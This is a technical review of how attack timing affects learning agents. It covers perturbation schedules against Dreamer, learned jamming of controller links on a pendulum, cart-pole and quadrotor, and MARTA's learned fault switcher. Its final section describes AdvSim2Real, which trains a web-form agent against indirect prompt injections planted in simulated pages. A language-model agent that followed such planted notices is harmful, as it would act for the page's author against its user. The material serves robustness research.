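Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns an internal model of its environment and carries a memory from frame to frame. The adversary always altered the agent's camera images in half of the frames, but the timing varied. It attacked in the first half of the episode, in the second half, or in every second frame.

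The table shows results for two of the agents on four simulated control tasks. A score of 1 would mean the agent earned the maximum return at every perturbation size tested, so lower scores mean more damage. Each score is an average over five gradient-based attacks and random noise.

| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| First half | 0.749 | 0.681 |
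| Every second frame | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Second half | 0.808 | 0.792 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.955 | 0.932 |

When each attack perturbed half of the frames, the early attack did the most damage and the late one the least, so timing matters here even when the number of perturbed frames is equal. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, arguing that early false images corrupt it and that the errors persist after the attack stops. However, early perturbations also have more of the episode left in which to reduce the return, which would make them more damaging even against an agent with no memory. Testing an agent without memory on the same tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

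The damage nearly disappeared when three clean frames followed each false one, presumably because the clean frames let the agent correct its beliefs. Sun and colleagues made their agents fail with far fewer perturbations, but their agents, tasks and method of choosing false observations were also different, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to timing.

All the schedules in the table are fixed in advance. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* comes closer to testing a choice of moments, though it caps the combined size of the perturbations instead of their number. In the game Lunar Lander, one adversary spread its budget evenly over five steps, while another could plan ahead and concentrate it on some of them. With a budget of 3, only the planning adversary reduced the agent's reward; with a budget of 5, both did, but the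 planning adversary reduced it much more. The stronger adversary again had two advantages, since it could both foresee the agent's motion and choose how to divide its budget among the steps.

Perturbing a well-chosen subset of steps can do more harm than perturbing every step. The 2021 workshop paper *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports this for continuous control, with a timing policy trained on top of a fixed method of perturbing observations. As with the looser cap that Liang and colleagues tested, an ideal adversary could not do worse with more freedom, so some of the fixed method's perturbations must have helped the agent or spoiled a later opportunity to attack, and the timing policy learned to skip them. Attacking every step is therefore a weaker baseline than it seems when the perturbations are imperfect. A simple schedule can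 be a stronger baseline. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned adversary that jams a controller's signals needed at least as much jamming on two of three tasks as one that starts at the first step.

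## Learned jamming of control signals compared with simple schedules

The experiments on game-playing agents rarely varied timing alone, because the stronger adversary usually chose better perturbations too. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* avoids this problem. Its adversary jams the wireless link between a controller and the machine it controls. The adversary can block commands but not alter them, so it can learn only when to block the link and for how long. The paper compares this adversary with simple rules that need no learning.

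### Blocked updates and held commands

The three simulated machines are a pendulum that has to stay upright, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor drone that hovers in a vertical plane. Each time step is 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for the other two.

Four controllers take turns as the agent on each machine. One, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), sends a new command every tick. An LQR is a standard design that multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix to get the command. The other three are neural networks that Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained in *Learning When to Act*. They are self-triggered, meaning that they output both a command and the wait before the next one, from one to eight ticks. Their reward includes a bonus for long waits, weighted 1, 6 or 14. If a safety filter predicts that the machine will leave the safe region, it replaces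 the network's command with an LQR command.

None of these controllers had been trained against a jammer. Haroon and colleagues had tested their method on machines up to 30% heavier or lighter than expected and with extra forces, but not with blocked commands. In the jamming experiment, the controllers stayed fixed while the adversary learned, so the results are about testing finished agents. The researchers leave training a controller against the jammer to future work.

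At each decision, the adversary either lets the next update through or blocks the link for one to eight ticks. While the link is blocked, the machine keeps carrying out the last command it received, which can do harm even if the command was correct when it arrived. For example, if a cart moves left to catch a pole falling left and then keeps moving, the pole swings past upright and falls to the right. An episode ends in a crash when an angle or position passes a fixed limit.

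The adversary's reward at decision $k$ is

$$\pm1+\frac{V(x_{k+1})}{V_{\text{scale}}}-w\left(\frac{\bar\tau_k}{\tau_{\max}}\right)^{2}+100\ \text{if the machine crashes}.$$

Here $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$ is a weighted squared distance from the balance point, and the first term is $+1$ if $V$ rose and $-1$ if it didn't. The penalty $w$ applies to $\bar\tau_k$, a running average of the block lengths in which the latest decision counts for one fifth. The longest possible block, $\tau_{\max}$, is eight ticks. The researchers first considered a crash bonus of 1,000, to mirror the controllers' crash penalty, but a bonus that large obscured the difference between blocking a lot and blocking a little.

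For each machine, 84 adversaries were trained with DQN, one for each combination of seven penalties (from 0.01 to 10), four controllers and three random seeds.

### How a price stands in for a budget

The researchers treat the sweep over prices as a way to explore different count budgets. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a plain price $c$ per blocked tick. Let $D$ be the damage a schedule does and $N$ the number of ticks it blocks. Suppose that the adversary's best schedule at price $c$ does damage $D_c$ with $N_c$ ticks. For every other schedule,

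$$D-cN\le D_c-cN_c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le D_c-c\,(N_c-N).$$

If the other schedule blocks no more than $N_c$ ticks, the right-hand side is at most $D_c$. The penalized adversary therefore finds the most damaging schedule for a budget of $N_c$ without being given that budget. Repeating this with other penalties gives the best schedules for other budgets. When episodes are random, the budget holds only on average, as with the constant penalty in the three-step example. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (2018) had already moved a jammer's energy limit into the jammer's objective in this way.

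Some budgets don't correspond to any fixed penalty per blocked tick. Suppose that blocking one tick does 1 unit of damage and blocking two in a row does 10. The adversary blocks both ticks if the penalty is below 5 per tick and neither if it is above 5, so no penalty makes it block exactly one. In control tasks, damage often grows faster than the number of blocked ticks, so a sweep over penalties can skip a whole range of budgets.

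The penalty in the experiment also depends on a running average, so it isn't a fixed amount per tick. After a quiet spell, a first eight-tick block adds a penalty of $0.04w$, a second one straight after it adds $0.13w$, and a third adds $0.24w$. Even at the highest weight, $w = 10$, these three blocks add up to about 4 points, compared with 100 for a crash. The sweep thus covers only adversaries for which a crash far outweighs the penalty. The penalty can affect how they reach the crash, but the sweep hardly tests when they would give up.

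### How many blocked ticks a crash takes

The researchers also derive a minimum number of blocked ticks. They approximate the machine by a linear system near its balance point and assume that the held command is the one that would keep it balanced there. Let $G_1$ be the largest factor by which one blocked tick can multiply the distance $\sqrt V$. Then one tick multiplies $V$ by at most $G_1^2$, and after $N$ blocked ticks

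$$V\le V_0\,G_1^{2N},$$

where $V_0$ is the value at the start. Updates that get through can't raise this limit, provided the controller always shrinks $V$ when nobody interferes. A crash requires $V$ to reach some value $V_{\text{crit}}$, so

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\ln G_1}.$$

For the pendulum, $G_1=1.22$ and $\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)=3.29$, which means that $V$ has to grow about 27-fold. The formula gives

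$$\frac{3.29}{2\ln1.22}=\frac{3.29}{0.398}=8.3,$$

and since ticks are whole, at least 9. As a check, eight ticks can multiply $V$ by at most 24 and nine by about 36. The same calculation gives 3 ticks for the cart-pole and 5 for the quadrotor.

Crashing the machines took far more ticks than the formula gives. When the researchers blocked the LQR controller continuously from the first tick, they needed 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. On the quadrotor, 80 ticks, the longest block they tried, crashed only 91%. A gap is expected because the formula assumes that the machine always moves in the direction in which it diverges fastest. The formula also uses the average starting value of $V$, so an episode that begins further from balance may need fewer ticks.

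The condition on the controller is a bigger weakness. The LQR controller meets it, but the neural networks are not guaranteed to. Haroon and colleagues compared their networks with a classical rule that chooses the longest wait for which the predicted $V$ still shrinks fast enough. The networks waited 1.45 to 3.5 times as long on average because they had learned to choose waits that break this condition. One of the cart-pole controllers in the jamming experiment lets the pole fall in 31% of episodes with no blocking, although according to the formula a fall should require at least 3 blocked ticks.

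### Why blocked updates do more harm together

Control theorists had already studied when a jammer should use a fixed number of blocks. In *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2016) studied a linear system in which a sensor sends a report to the controller at every step. When a report doesn't arrive, the controller predicts the state from its last estimate, and random noise makes the prediction drift from the true state. The next report that arrives resets the error to zero.

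If the state is a single number that doubles at each step, and the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error is 1 after one missing report, $1+4=5$ after two in a row and $1+4+16=21$ after three. An adversary with three blocks can use them in different ways:

| Schedule | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Three separate blocks | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Two in a row and one alone | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 |
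| Three in a row | 1 + 5 + 21 = 27 |

The general proof works by moving one block at a time. Moving a block from a shorter run to the end of a longer one removes a small error and adds a larger one, so each move helps the adversary until all its blocks form a single run. The result also holds if each jamming attempt succeeds only with some probability. In a simulation of this system with 20 blocks per 100 steps, evenly spaced blocks did barely more harm than no blocks. Two runs of ten did more, and one run of 20 did the most.

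A run of consecutive blocks has the same effect wherever it starts in the adversary's active period. With three blocks in five steps, the adversary can start at step 1, 2 or 3. The error depends on the noise and the number of missing reports but not on the state of the machine, so in this model the adversary gains nothing by waiting for a vulnerable moment. The theorem only requires the blocks to be consecutive, so an adversary can follow it without observing anything.

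The starting point does matter if the network also loses reports by itself. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Sequence with Energy Constraint Over Lossy Networks* (Li and Qin, 2018) shows that the run should then be in the middle of the period, because random losses can lengthen it at both ends. A run at the edge of the period could be lengthened at only one. The result is for a remote estimator that tracks the state without controlling it. The full version, *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling with Energy Constraint over Packet-Dropping Networks* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018), separately analyzes an adversary that cares only about the error at the last step.

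The grouping of blocked commands can matter when a crash ends the episode, because one long block can be decisive even if blocking takes up a tiny share of the total time. The stability condition in De Persis and Tesi's *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013) doesn't capture this. They also assume that the machine holds its last command, and they allow any pattern of blocking whose total duration up to time $t$ is at most $\kappa+t/\tau$. They prove that a controller that keeps retrying stays stable if $\tau$ is large enough, regardless of $\kappa$, the allowance that permits one long block. Stability here means that the machine eventually returns to balance. Before it does, it may stray by an amount that grows exponentially with $\kappa$ in their bound, and a pendulum that hits the floor in that time can't recover. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) limits how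 often blocking starts as well as how long it lasts, because many very short blocks could otherwise hit every update of a controller that samples only at intervals.

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* extends a weaker form of the grouping result to self-triggered controllers. Each update that gets through multiplies the upper limit $V_0G_1^{2N}$ by a factor below 1. Among schedules with the same $N$, the limit is therefore highest when no updates get through between the blocked ticks. A schedule with a higher limit can still reach a lower value. For example, an unbroken block might have a limit of 100 and reach 20, while a split schedule has a limit of 60 and reaches 50. In the experiments, split schedules sometimes beat continuous blocking.

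### Learned, greedy and periodic blocking

The periodic rule blocks four ticks, lets one update through, and repeats. The greedy rule simulates the machine one tick ahead under the held command and blocks for eight ticks if $V$ would rise. It has access to the same state as the learned adversary.

The table shows the average blocked time, in seconds, for episodes that ended in a crash, at a price of 10. A lower number means the crash took less blocking. Percentages in brackets show the share of episodes that crashed, if below 100%. For the learned adversary, ± shows the standard deviation across the three seeds.

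| Controller | Average wait between updates | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 0.050 | 1.400 (3%) | 1.076 (87%) | 1.136 ± 0.068 |
| Pendulum, weight 1 | 0.276 | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 ± 0.100 |
| Pendulum, weight 6 | 0.398 | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 ± 0.050 |
| Pendulum, weight 14 | 0.382 | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 ± 0.073 |
| Cart-pole, LQR | 0.040 | no crashes | 0.889 (95%) | 0.876 ± 0.033 |
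| Cart-pole, weight 1 | 0.087 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 ± 0.188 |
| Cart-pole, weight 6 | 0.201 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 ± 0.000 |
| Cart-pole, weight 14 | 0.316 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 ± 0.014 |
| Quadrotor, LQR | 0.040 | 1.994 | 2.074 (58%) | 0.755 ± 0.099 |
| Quadrotor, weight 1 | 0.108 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 ± 0.868 |
| Quadrotor, weight 6 | 0.206 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 ± 0.750 |
| Quadrotor, weight 14 | 0.257 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 ± 0.195 |

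The learned adversary crashed every controller on every machine in all episodes. The simple rules were just as reliable against the self-triggered controllers, but not against the LQR controller, where the greedy rule failed in 42% of quadrotor episodes and the periodic rule failed in 97% of pendulum episodes.

Some of the failures against LQR probably come from how the rules were set up. With four-tick blocks, a fresh command reaches the pendulum every 0.25 seconds, which is evidently often enough to keep it upright. Haroon and colleagues found that the same LQR design loses control if it updates only every 0.4 seconds. A periodic rule with eight-tick blocks would leave 0.45 seconds between commands, so it would very likely crash the pendulum too.

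The greedy rule's result on the quadrotor is also odd because the rule crashed the quadrotor in 58% of episodes, while blocking the first 80 ticks crashed it in 91%. The greedy rule lets an update through whenever $V$ isn't about to rise, and that may be enough for the controller to recover. The reliability comparison doesn't include the simplest rule, which is to start blocking at the first tick and never stop.

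Against LQR on the pendulum and the cart-pole, the learned adversary blocked the link from the first tick of every episode, in one unbroken run. It needed 34 and 35 ticks to crash 95% of episodes, while a fixed block from the start needed 30 on both machines. Learning when to act therefore did not reduce the number of ticks needed, and the adversary had in effect arrived at the single run from the older theory.

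On the quadrotor, the learned adversary needed 31 ticks, while immediate blocking needed more than 80. It typically let one tick pass before it struck and split its blocking into an average of 1.79 runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the quadrotor having three ways to crash (tilting too far, drifting too far sideways, or drifting too far vertically), which a schedule can exploit in combination. Another possibility is that the adversary waits for a strong corrective command and then holds it, so that the correction throws the drone off balance. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

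### Controllers that leave gaps

Among the three LQR controllers, learned timing gave an advantage only against the quadrotor's. Against the self-triggered cart-pole controllers with weights 6 and 14, the learned adversary used less blocked time than either rule, by margins well outside the spread between seeds. It also used less against the self-triggered quadrotor controller with weight 14, though the advantage was less clear. Against the quadrotor controllers with weights 1 and 6, the periodic rule crashed the drone with about half as much blocked time as the learned adversary. The researchers suggest that the periodic rhythm happened to match the controllers' own. They also attribute the result to the $\pm1$ term in the reward, which favors any drift away from balance, however small, and so encourages the adversary to block when little is at stake.

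Under a self-triggered controller, the machine holds its last command between updates, which helps the adversary without adding to its blocked time. In one cart-pole episode against the controller with weight 14, the learned adversary waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then blocked for about 0.32 seconds until the pole fell. The greedy rule blocked continuously, and the pole fell after 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds under the learned adversary. Most of the saving in blocked time came from not blocking while the pole was already drifting. This may also be why periodic blocking needed less blocked time than the greedy rule against all six self-triggered controllers on the cart-pole and the quadrotor.

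These controllers also keep a smaller safety margin. In the earlier tests by Haroon and colleagues, the best long-waiting cart-pole controller let the pole stray about 23 times as far from upright as LQR did over a whole episode. Against the cart-pole controller with weight 6, the learned adversary's average of 0.320 seconds equals one block of the maximum length. That is a very small budget, but this controller lets the pole fall in 31% of episodes even without an adversary.

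To test how much the adversary depends on seeing the state, the researchers added noise to its observations and retrained it against the quadrotor controller with weight 14. Even when the noise was larger than the typical starting values of the state, the adversary crashed the quadrotor in every episode with 0.631 seconds of blocking, about the same as the 0.654 seconds it needed without noise. When it could see positions but not speeds, it still crashed the quadrotor every time, with 0.681 seconds of blocking. The adversary may be relying on coarse signs that remain visible through the noise, such as a large tilt, or it may have learned something close to a fixed schedule. Comparing it with the best fixed schedule could settle this, but the experiment includes neither that comparison nor a random-timing baseline.

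## A learned switch that decides when a teammate fails

The controllers in the jamming experiment stayed fixed while the jammer trained, so they never learned to cope with it. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) let both sides learn in *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*. Their method, MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm), trains a team of agents that share one reward, while a learned switch decides at each step whether one of them malfunctions, and which one. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*.

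### Acting only when it pays

MARTA builds on a method for a single agent that pays for every action, for example in fuel or trading fees. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, call it LICRA. It has no adversary. One policy proposes an action, and a second policy decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action and 0 stands for doing nothing, the best achievable value satisfies

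$$V(s)=\max\Big\{\underbrace{\max_a\big[R(s,a)-c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]}_{\text{act}},\ \underbrace{R(s,0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')}_{\text{wait}}\Big\}.$$

The agent should act only where the first term is at least as large as the second. This rule has the same form as the strike-or-wait recursion of Mannor and colleagues, except that a penalty replaces the lost perturbation.

Another version of LICRA allows at most $n$ actions. A counter $z_t$ starts at $n$ and falls by one with each action. The counter is part of the state, so the policies can depend on it. If it drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty $-\Delta$ in place of its reward. The adversary that Sun and colleagues trained against game-playing agents had a similar cap but couldn't observe how much of it was left.

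A driving simulator task penalized any acceleration or braking by a fixed amount, plus more for harder use of the pedals. LICRA built on the standard algorithm PPO averaged a score of 2.63, while PPO alone averaged 0.24. Part of this gap arises because an ordinary policy that picks its acceleration from a continuous range almost never picks exactly zero, so it incurs the fixed penalty at nearly every step. LICRA's separate switch makes it easy to do nothing. But LICRA also did better in an investment task where "do nothing" was already one of three options (26.40 against 19.60).

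Another test used a single-lane road with three zones, each with a different penalty for driving too slowly. As the fixed charge rose, the agent saved its accelerations for the zones with the highest penalties. MARTA makes an adversary selective in this way.

### How the switcher causes a fault

The adversary in MARTA has two parts: a timing policy called the switcher, and a fault policy that controls the malfunctioning agent. At each step:

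1. Every agent proposes an action based on what it can observe.
2. The fault policy proposes a faulty action for every agent.
3. The switcher picks 0 for no fault, or the number of one agent.
4. The environment carries out the agents' own actions, except that the chosen agent's action gives way to the faulty one.

The faulty action may be random, like that of a robot whose sensors have failed, or it may be the action that the fault policy estimates will do the most harm. The team learns to maximise its return with these faults present. The switcher learns to lower that return, and each fault subtracts an activation cost $c$ from the switcher's reward only. After training, the experimenter removes the switcher and the fault policy, so the team runs as fast as an ordinary one.

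In one version of the algorithm, the switcher chooses when a fault starts but not when it ends. Once an agent has failed, it recovers with a fixed probability at each later step. The listed recovery probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.95, so the average fault length ranges from 2 steps down to 1.05. The switcher receives a penalty of $c$ for every faulty step, which discourages long faults as well as frequent ones.

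### What the price does while the team learns

The switcher should cause a fault when the expected damage exceeds the activation cost $c$, but this damage changes during training. Suppose $c=2$ and a fault at a road junction initially makes the team lose 10 points. The team learns to leave more space there, and the damage falls to 1.5. The switcher then stops causing faults at the junction, and the team gets no more practice with them unless it forgets and becomes vulnerable again. The activation cost therefore also determines how vulnerable the team can remain. With a count budget of one fault per episode, the switcher would instead move on to the next most damaging moment.

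The right cost also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the MARTA experiments, a team's average return is below 1 in one task and above 400 in another, so a cost of 1 would rule out almost every fault in the first and hardly matter in the second.

As $c$ approaches zero, the switcher becomes an always-on adversary, yet Mguni and colleagues use $c=0$ in their experiments unless they state otherwise. A learned switcher may still leave some steps alone, because SAC, its training algorithm, rewards some randomness. But with $c=0$, its objective gives it no reason to avoid a fault that does even slight harm. Mguni and colleagues argue that the switcher causes no more faults than necessary because an unnecessary one would lower its payoff, but this reasoning holds only if $c$ is above zero.

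### Gains over the base learner

MARTA works on top of existing algorithms for training teams. The main one here is QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the whole team. The experiments cover four environments:

- In Traffic Junction, cars cross intersections on a grid without colliding.
- In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food, but only if the agents next to it have a high enough combined level.
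- In SimpleTag, several pursuers try to catch an evader.
- In the StarCraft tasks, a team of units fights a battle.

The table shows the average return under faults at the end of training, with the standard deviation across three seeds.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
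| SimpleTag | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8 agents | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 24.8% |

All six averages improved, but three seeds is a small sample for differences of this size. On the StarCraft map with eight agents, the gain of 0.39 is about as large as the variation between seeds. In Traffic Junction, the gain of 6.0 is only slightly larger than MARTA's standard deviation of 4.7. SimpleTag gives the clearest result. The gain of 114.9% on the smallest StarCraft map looks large mainly because QMIX scored so low there.

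The foraging gain may be partly due to problems with QMIX, whose results varied widely between seeds. VDN, a simpler algorithm that sums the agents' individual values, already averaged 0.94 without MARTA, despite a higher listed fault rate, and rose only to 0.97 with it. But in Traffic Junction, MARTA improved VDN's performance by 37.8%, and VDN's results varied little between seeds, so MARTA's benefits there are not limited to QMIX.

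Training with the switcher can also be slow. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished ahead of QMIX alone, but its cumulative return over training was 42% worse.

### Where the switcher struck

Mguni and colleagues mapped where the learned switcher caused faults in Traffic Junction. Most faults were at the intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave the grid. Many were also at corners and side entrances, where a car may have to merge into heavy traffic. They explain that a fault in these places can spread and disrupt the cars that follow.

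This pattern is plausible, but a map of fault positions doesn't prove that the switcher chose them well. Cars from several roads pass through the same intersection and may wait there. If four times as many cars use an intersection square as a side-road square, a switcher that picks its moments at random will also cause about four times as many faults there. To separate the switcher's choices from the effect of traffic, the map would need to show the share of visits that led to a fault, or appear next to the same map for a random switcher.

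### A random trigger with no fault count

Plain QMIX was also trained with faults, which occurred at random with a fixed probability per step of 0.1 in Traffic Junction and SimpleTag and 0.2 in foraging. But the two methods differed in more than the timing of faults. In the main experiments, the malfunctioning agent took random actions under QMIX and worst-case actions under MARTA. MARTA's switcher could also choose which agent failed and how many faults to cause. Any of these differences could explain the gains in the table.

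A separate test comes closer to isolating the learned switcher by replacing it with a random one that tosses a weighted coin at every step. This would be the random-timing baseline if both versions caused the same number of faults, but Mguni and colleagues give no fault counts for either, so there is no evidence that they matched them. Any difference in how well the two versions train the team therefore can't be credited to timing.

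In an invented example, an episode has 50 steps, and a fault does serious harm at only 5 of them. The learned switcher causes 15 faults, including one at each of the 5 critical steps. The table compares this switcher with two random triggers.

| Trigger | Faults per episode | Faults at critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 15 | 5 |
| Random, probability 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Random, probability 0.3 | 15 | 1.5 |

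The team trained with the learned switcher gets ten times as much practice with faults at critical steps as the team trained with the first random trigger, but it also gets three times as much practice with faults overall. Either difference could explain better performance. Only the second random trigger causes as many faults in total as the switcher. If the team trained with that trigger did just as well, the number of faults would explain the improvement, rather than their learned timing.

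With $c=0$, the fault counts are especially likely to differ, because nothing keeps the switcher's fault rate close to the random trigger's. The switcher's count can also change during training. A switcher that causes many faults early and few later may have the same average as a random trigger but train the team differently. Ruling this out would require recording how many faults the switcher caused in each episode, and in which agents, then training another team with the same faults placed at random steps.

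The number of faults during training may also explain a different result. Mguni and colleagues raised the probability of a fault at each step in Traffic Junction and found that QMIX got much worse while QMIX with MARTA did not. They credit the switcher, which they say helps the team adapt to changing and persistent failures. But a team trained with faults at most steps would probably also withstand frequent faults, however the training faults were timed.

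These tests also trigger the faults at random, so they don't measure how well the finished teams cope with faults at the worst moments. Training a new switcher against each finished team would test this directly, as Pinto and colleagues did with their adversary for simulated robots.

In one experiment, on Traffic Junction, the switcher caused fewer faults as the cost $c$ increased. This shows that the cost controls the switcher, as expected from the objective, but it doesn't establish that the remaining faults came at the most useful moments for training. The researchers note that a high cost may make the team less robust, so fewer faults are not necessarily better.

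### Faults that differ from those in training

MARTA was also compared with EIR, a method taken from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning As A Bayesian Game*. In EIR, an agent forms beliefs about which teammates are reliable, cooperates with those it trusts and limits the harm the others can do. The two methods did about equally well when the test used the same kind of faults as training, but MARTA did better when the test changed which agents were likely to fail or how they behaved when they did.

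The second result is more relevant to practice, because nobody knows exactly how a system will fail. It fits the idea that a switcher prepares a team for a wider range of faults by moving between agents and situations. But EIR differs from MARTA both in the faults its agents meet and in how they reason about each other, so the comparison is weak evidence about timing. MARTA's teams also did worse when the faults changed.

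### What the convergence theorems assume

Mguni and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stable solution in which the team and the switcher each respond as well as possible to the other. The proofs cover values stored in a table and values computed as a weighted sum of fixed features, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

The proofs rest on three main assumptions:

1. The process that generates the states is stationary and ergodic, which means that its long-run behaviour is steady and doesn't depend on where it started.
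2. The rewards have a finite mean square, which is true of any task with bounded rewards.
3. Whatever policy the switcher follows, it causes only a finite number of faults in total.

The first and third assumptions conflict. If the process returns to a busy junction forever, a switcher that causes a fault on every visit will cause infinitely many faults. Ending each episode after a fixed number of steps makes the third assumption true, but a process that starts in a particular state and then stops isn't stationary. A count budget has the same problem, because the remaining budget can only fall.

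The theorems also give the team more information than it has in the experiments. When a fault occurs, the formula takes

$$\min_{i,\,a^i}\ \max_{a^{-i}}\ Q\big(s,(a^i,a^{-i})\big),$$

where $a^i$ is the faulty action and $a^{-i}$ are the actions of the other agents. The adversary chooses first, so the others can respond to the faulty action before it takes effect. Suppose that two robots carrying a table must go through the same door, left or right, and earn 1 if they do. If the healthy robot sees which door the faulty one has chosen, it can always follow and earn 1. If they choose at the same time, the healthy robot can guarantee only 0.5 on average, by choosing at random. In the experiments, the agents choose their actions from their own observations, without seeing the faulty action first.

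Anyone implementing the method should also check the rule for causing a fault, because the main text and the pseudocode for the table-based version reverse the comparison needed for a switcher that minimises the team's value. A formula in the appendix gives the correct comparison.

### A minimax value in a nonzero-sum game

Because of the activation cost, Mguni and colleagues call the game nonzero-sum. Yet their main theorem gives it a single minimax value,

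$$v^*(s)=\min_{g}\max_{\pi}v(s\mid\pi,g)=\max_{\pi}\min_{g}v(s\mid\pi,g),$$

where $g$ is the switcher's policy and $\pi$ is the team's. That is the standard solution of a zero-sum game. The recursion behind the theorem produces this value by adding $c$ whenever a fault occurs and then letting the team maximise the result. In effect, the team receives the switcher's payment.

That would make no difference if the team couldn't affect the number of faults. But it can, because its actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose that a team can take a fast route worth 10 or a slow route worth 8. A fault on the fast route costs the team 3, and no fault is possible on the slow one. With $c=2$, the switcher causes a fault on the fast route because the damage exceeds the cost. (The numbers are invented.)

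| Route | Team's actual return | Return plus activation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a fault | 7 | 9 |
| Slow | 8 | 8 |

A team that maximises its actual return takes the slow route, but the team in the theorem takes the fast one because it receives 2 from the switcher. Zhang, Hu and Başar found a more extreme form of this incentive in the linear systems they studied.

In MARTA's algorithm, the team's reward doesn't include $c$, so the team would learn to take the slow route. The training procedure is sensible, but the theorem describes a slightly different game. The two games are the same when $c=0$, the default in the experiments, but then no penalty makes the switcher selective.

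### A budget for an episode or for all of training

Because a suitable cost can be hard to find, Mguni and colleagues also describe MARTA-B, which limits the number of faults to $n$. As in LICRA, the remaining budget becomes part of the state. The paper leaves it unclear what period the budget covers. The constraint adds up the faults over all training episodes:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\mathbf 1\big[\text{fault at step } t \text{ of episode } k\big]\le n.$$

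The counter for the remaining budget, however, sums only over steps $t$ and has no episode index. The pseudocode resets the environment at the start of each episode but doesn't specify whether the counter also returns to $n$.

The two readings lead to very different training. Suppose the budget is 1,000 faults and training lasts 10,000 episodes of 50 steps each. If the budget covers all of training, the switcher can cause at most one fault per ten episodes on average. If the budget resets every episode, it has no effect, because the switcher can't cause more than 50 faults in 50 steps.

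A single budget for all of training also creates a harder timing problem. The switcher would have to decide whether to use a fault on the current team or save it for a later version with different weaknesses. It couldn't decide this from the state and the remaining budget alone, because the value of waiting depends on what the team will learn. If the switcher used up its budget early, the team would spend the rest of training without faults and might forget how to handle them.

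The convergence proof for MARTA-B relies on an earlier result about adding a budget to the state. LICRA uses the same technique, with a counter that starts at $n$ and covers a single run, which fits a per-episode budget much better. The experiments don't settle whether the budget is per episode, since they vary the activation cost but not a budget. Mguni and colleagues describe the budget as a replacement for the cost, but the pseudocode for MARTA-B still applies a cost $c$ to the switcher for each fault. Unless $c$ is zero, the switcher may leave part of its budget unused when the remaining faults would do too little damage to outweigh $c$.

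## A web agent trained against one timed injection per run

It is unclear whether the cap in the budgeted version of MARTA covers one episode or all of training. The adversary in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler limit of one perturbation per run. The agent is a language model that fills in forms on websites, and the perturbation is a misleading notice on one of the pages it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone who can write on a page plants an instruction there, hoping the agent will follow it instead of its user. The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the page, because it needs the values and buttons there.

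### A simulated web and a judge

Hashmi and colleagues train the agent on simulated web pages, which avoids needing a working site for every task. The agent chooses an action, such as filling a field or clicking a button, and a world model, the language model WebWorld-14B, generates the resulting page as text. The run ends when the agent sends a final message or has taken 12 actions. Another language model, the judge, then determines from the record of the run whether the agent did what the user asked. The world model and the judge stay fixed throughout training.

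The first page is always clean. To inject a notice into a later page, the adversary passes an instruction to the world model along with the agent's latest action, and the world model writes the next page with a notice in the style of the site. This changes the environment's response, and later pages build on the altered one. If the adversary asks for something that no page author could do, such as removing the whole site, the world model tends to weaken the request or drop it.

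The test set has 150 form-filling tasks. In some, the agent has to find the cheapest item that meets several conditions. In others, it has to correct a billing record and review it before submitting. Every form includes two fields the agent must leave unchanged and two buttons it must never press. Fifty of the tasks are close variants of eight parent tasks, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

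### Tasks the agent solves half the time

The agent, the adversary and a third policy, the curriculum, all start from the same small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. The curriculum writes training tasks, each consisting of a goal and a starting page. The agent attempts each task several times, and $p$ is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. Apart from a penalty for repetitive tasks, the curriculum's reward is

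$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

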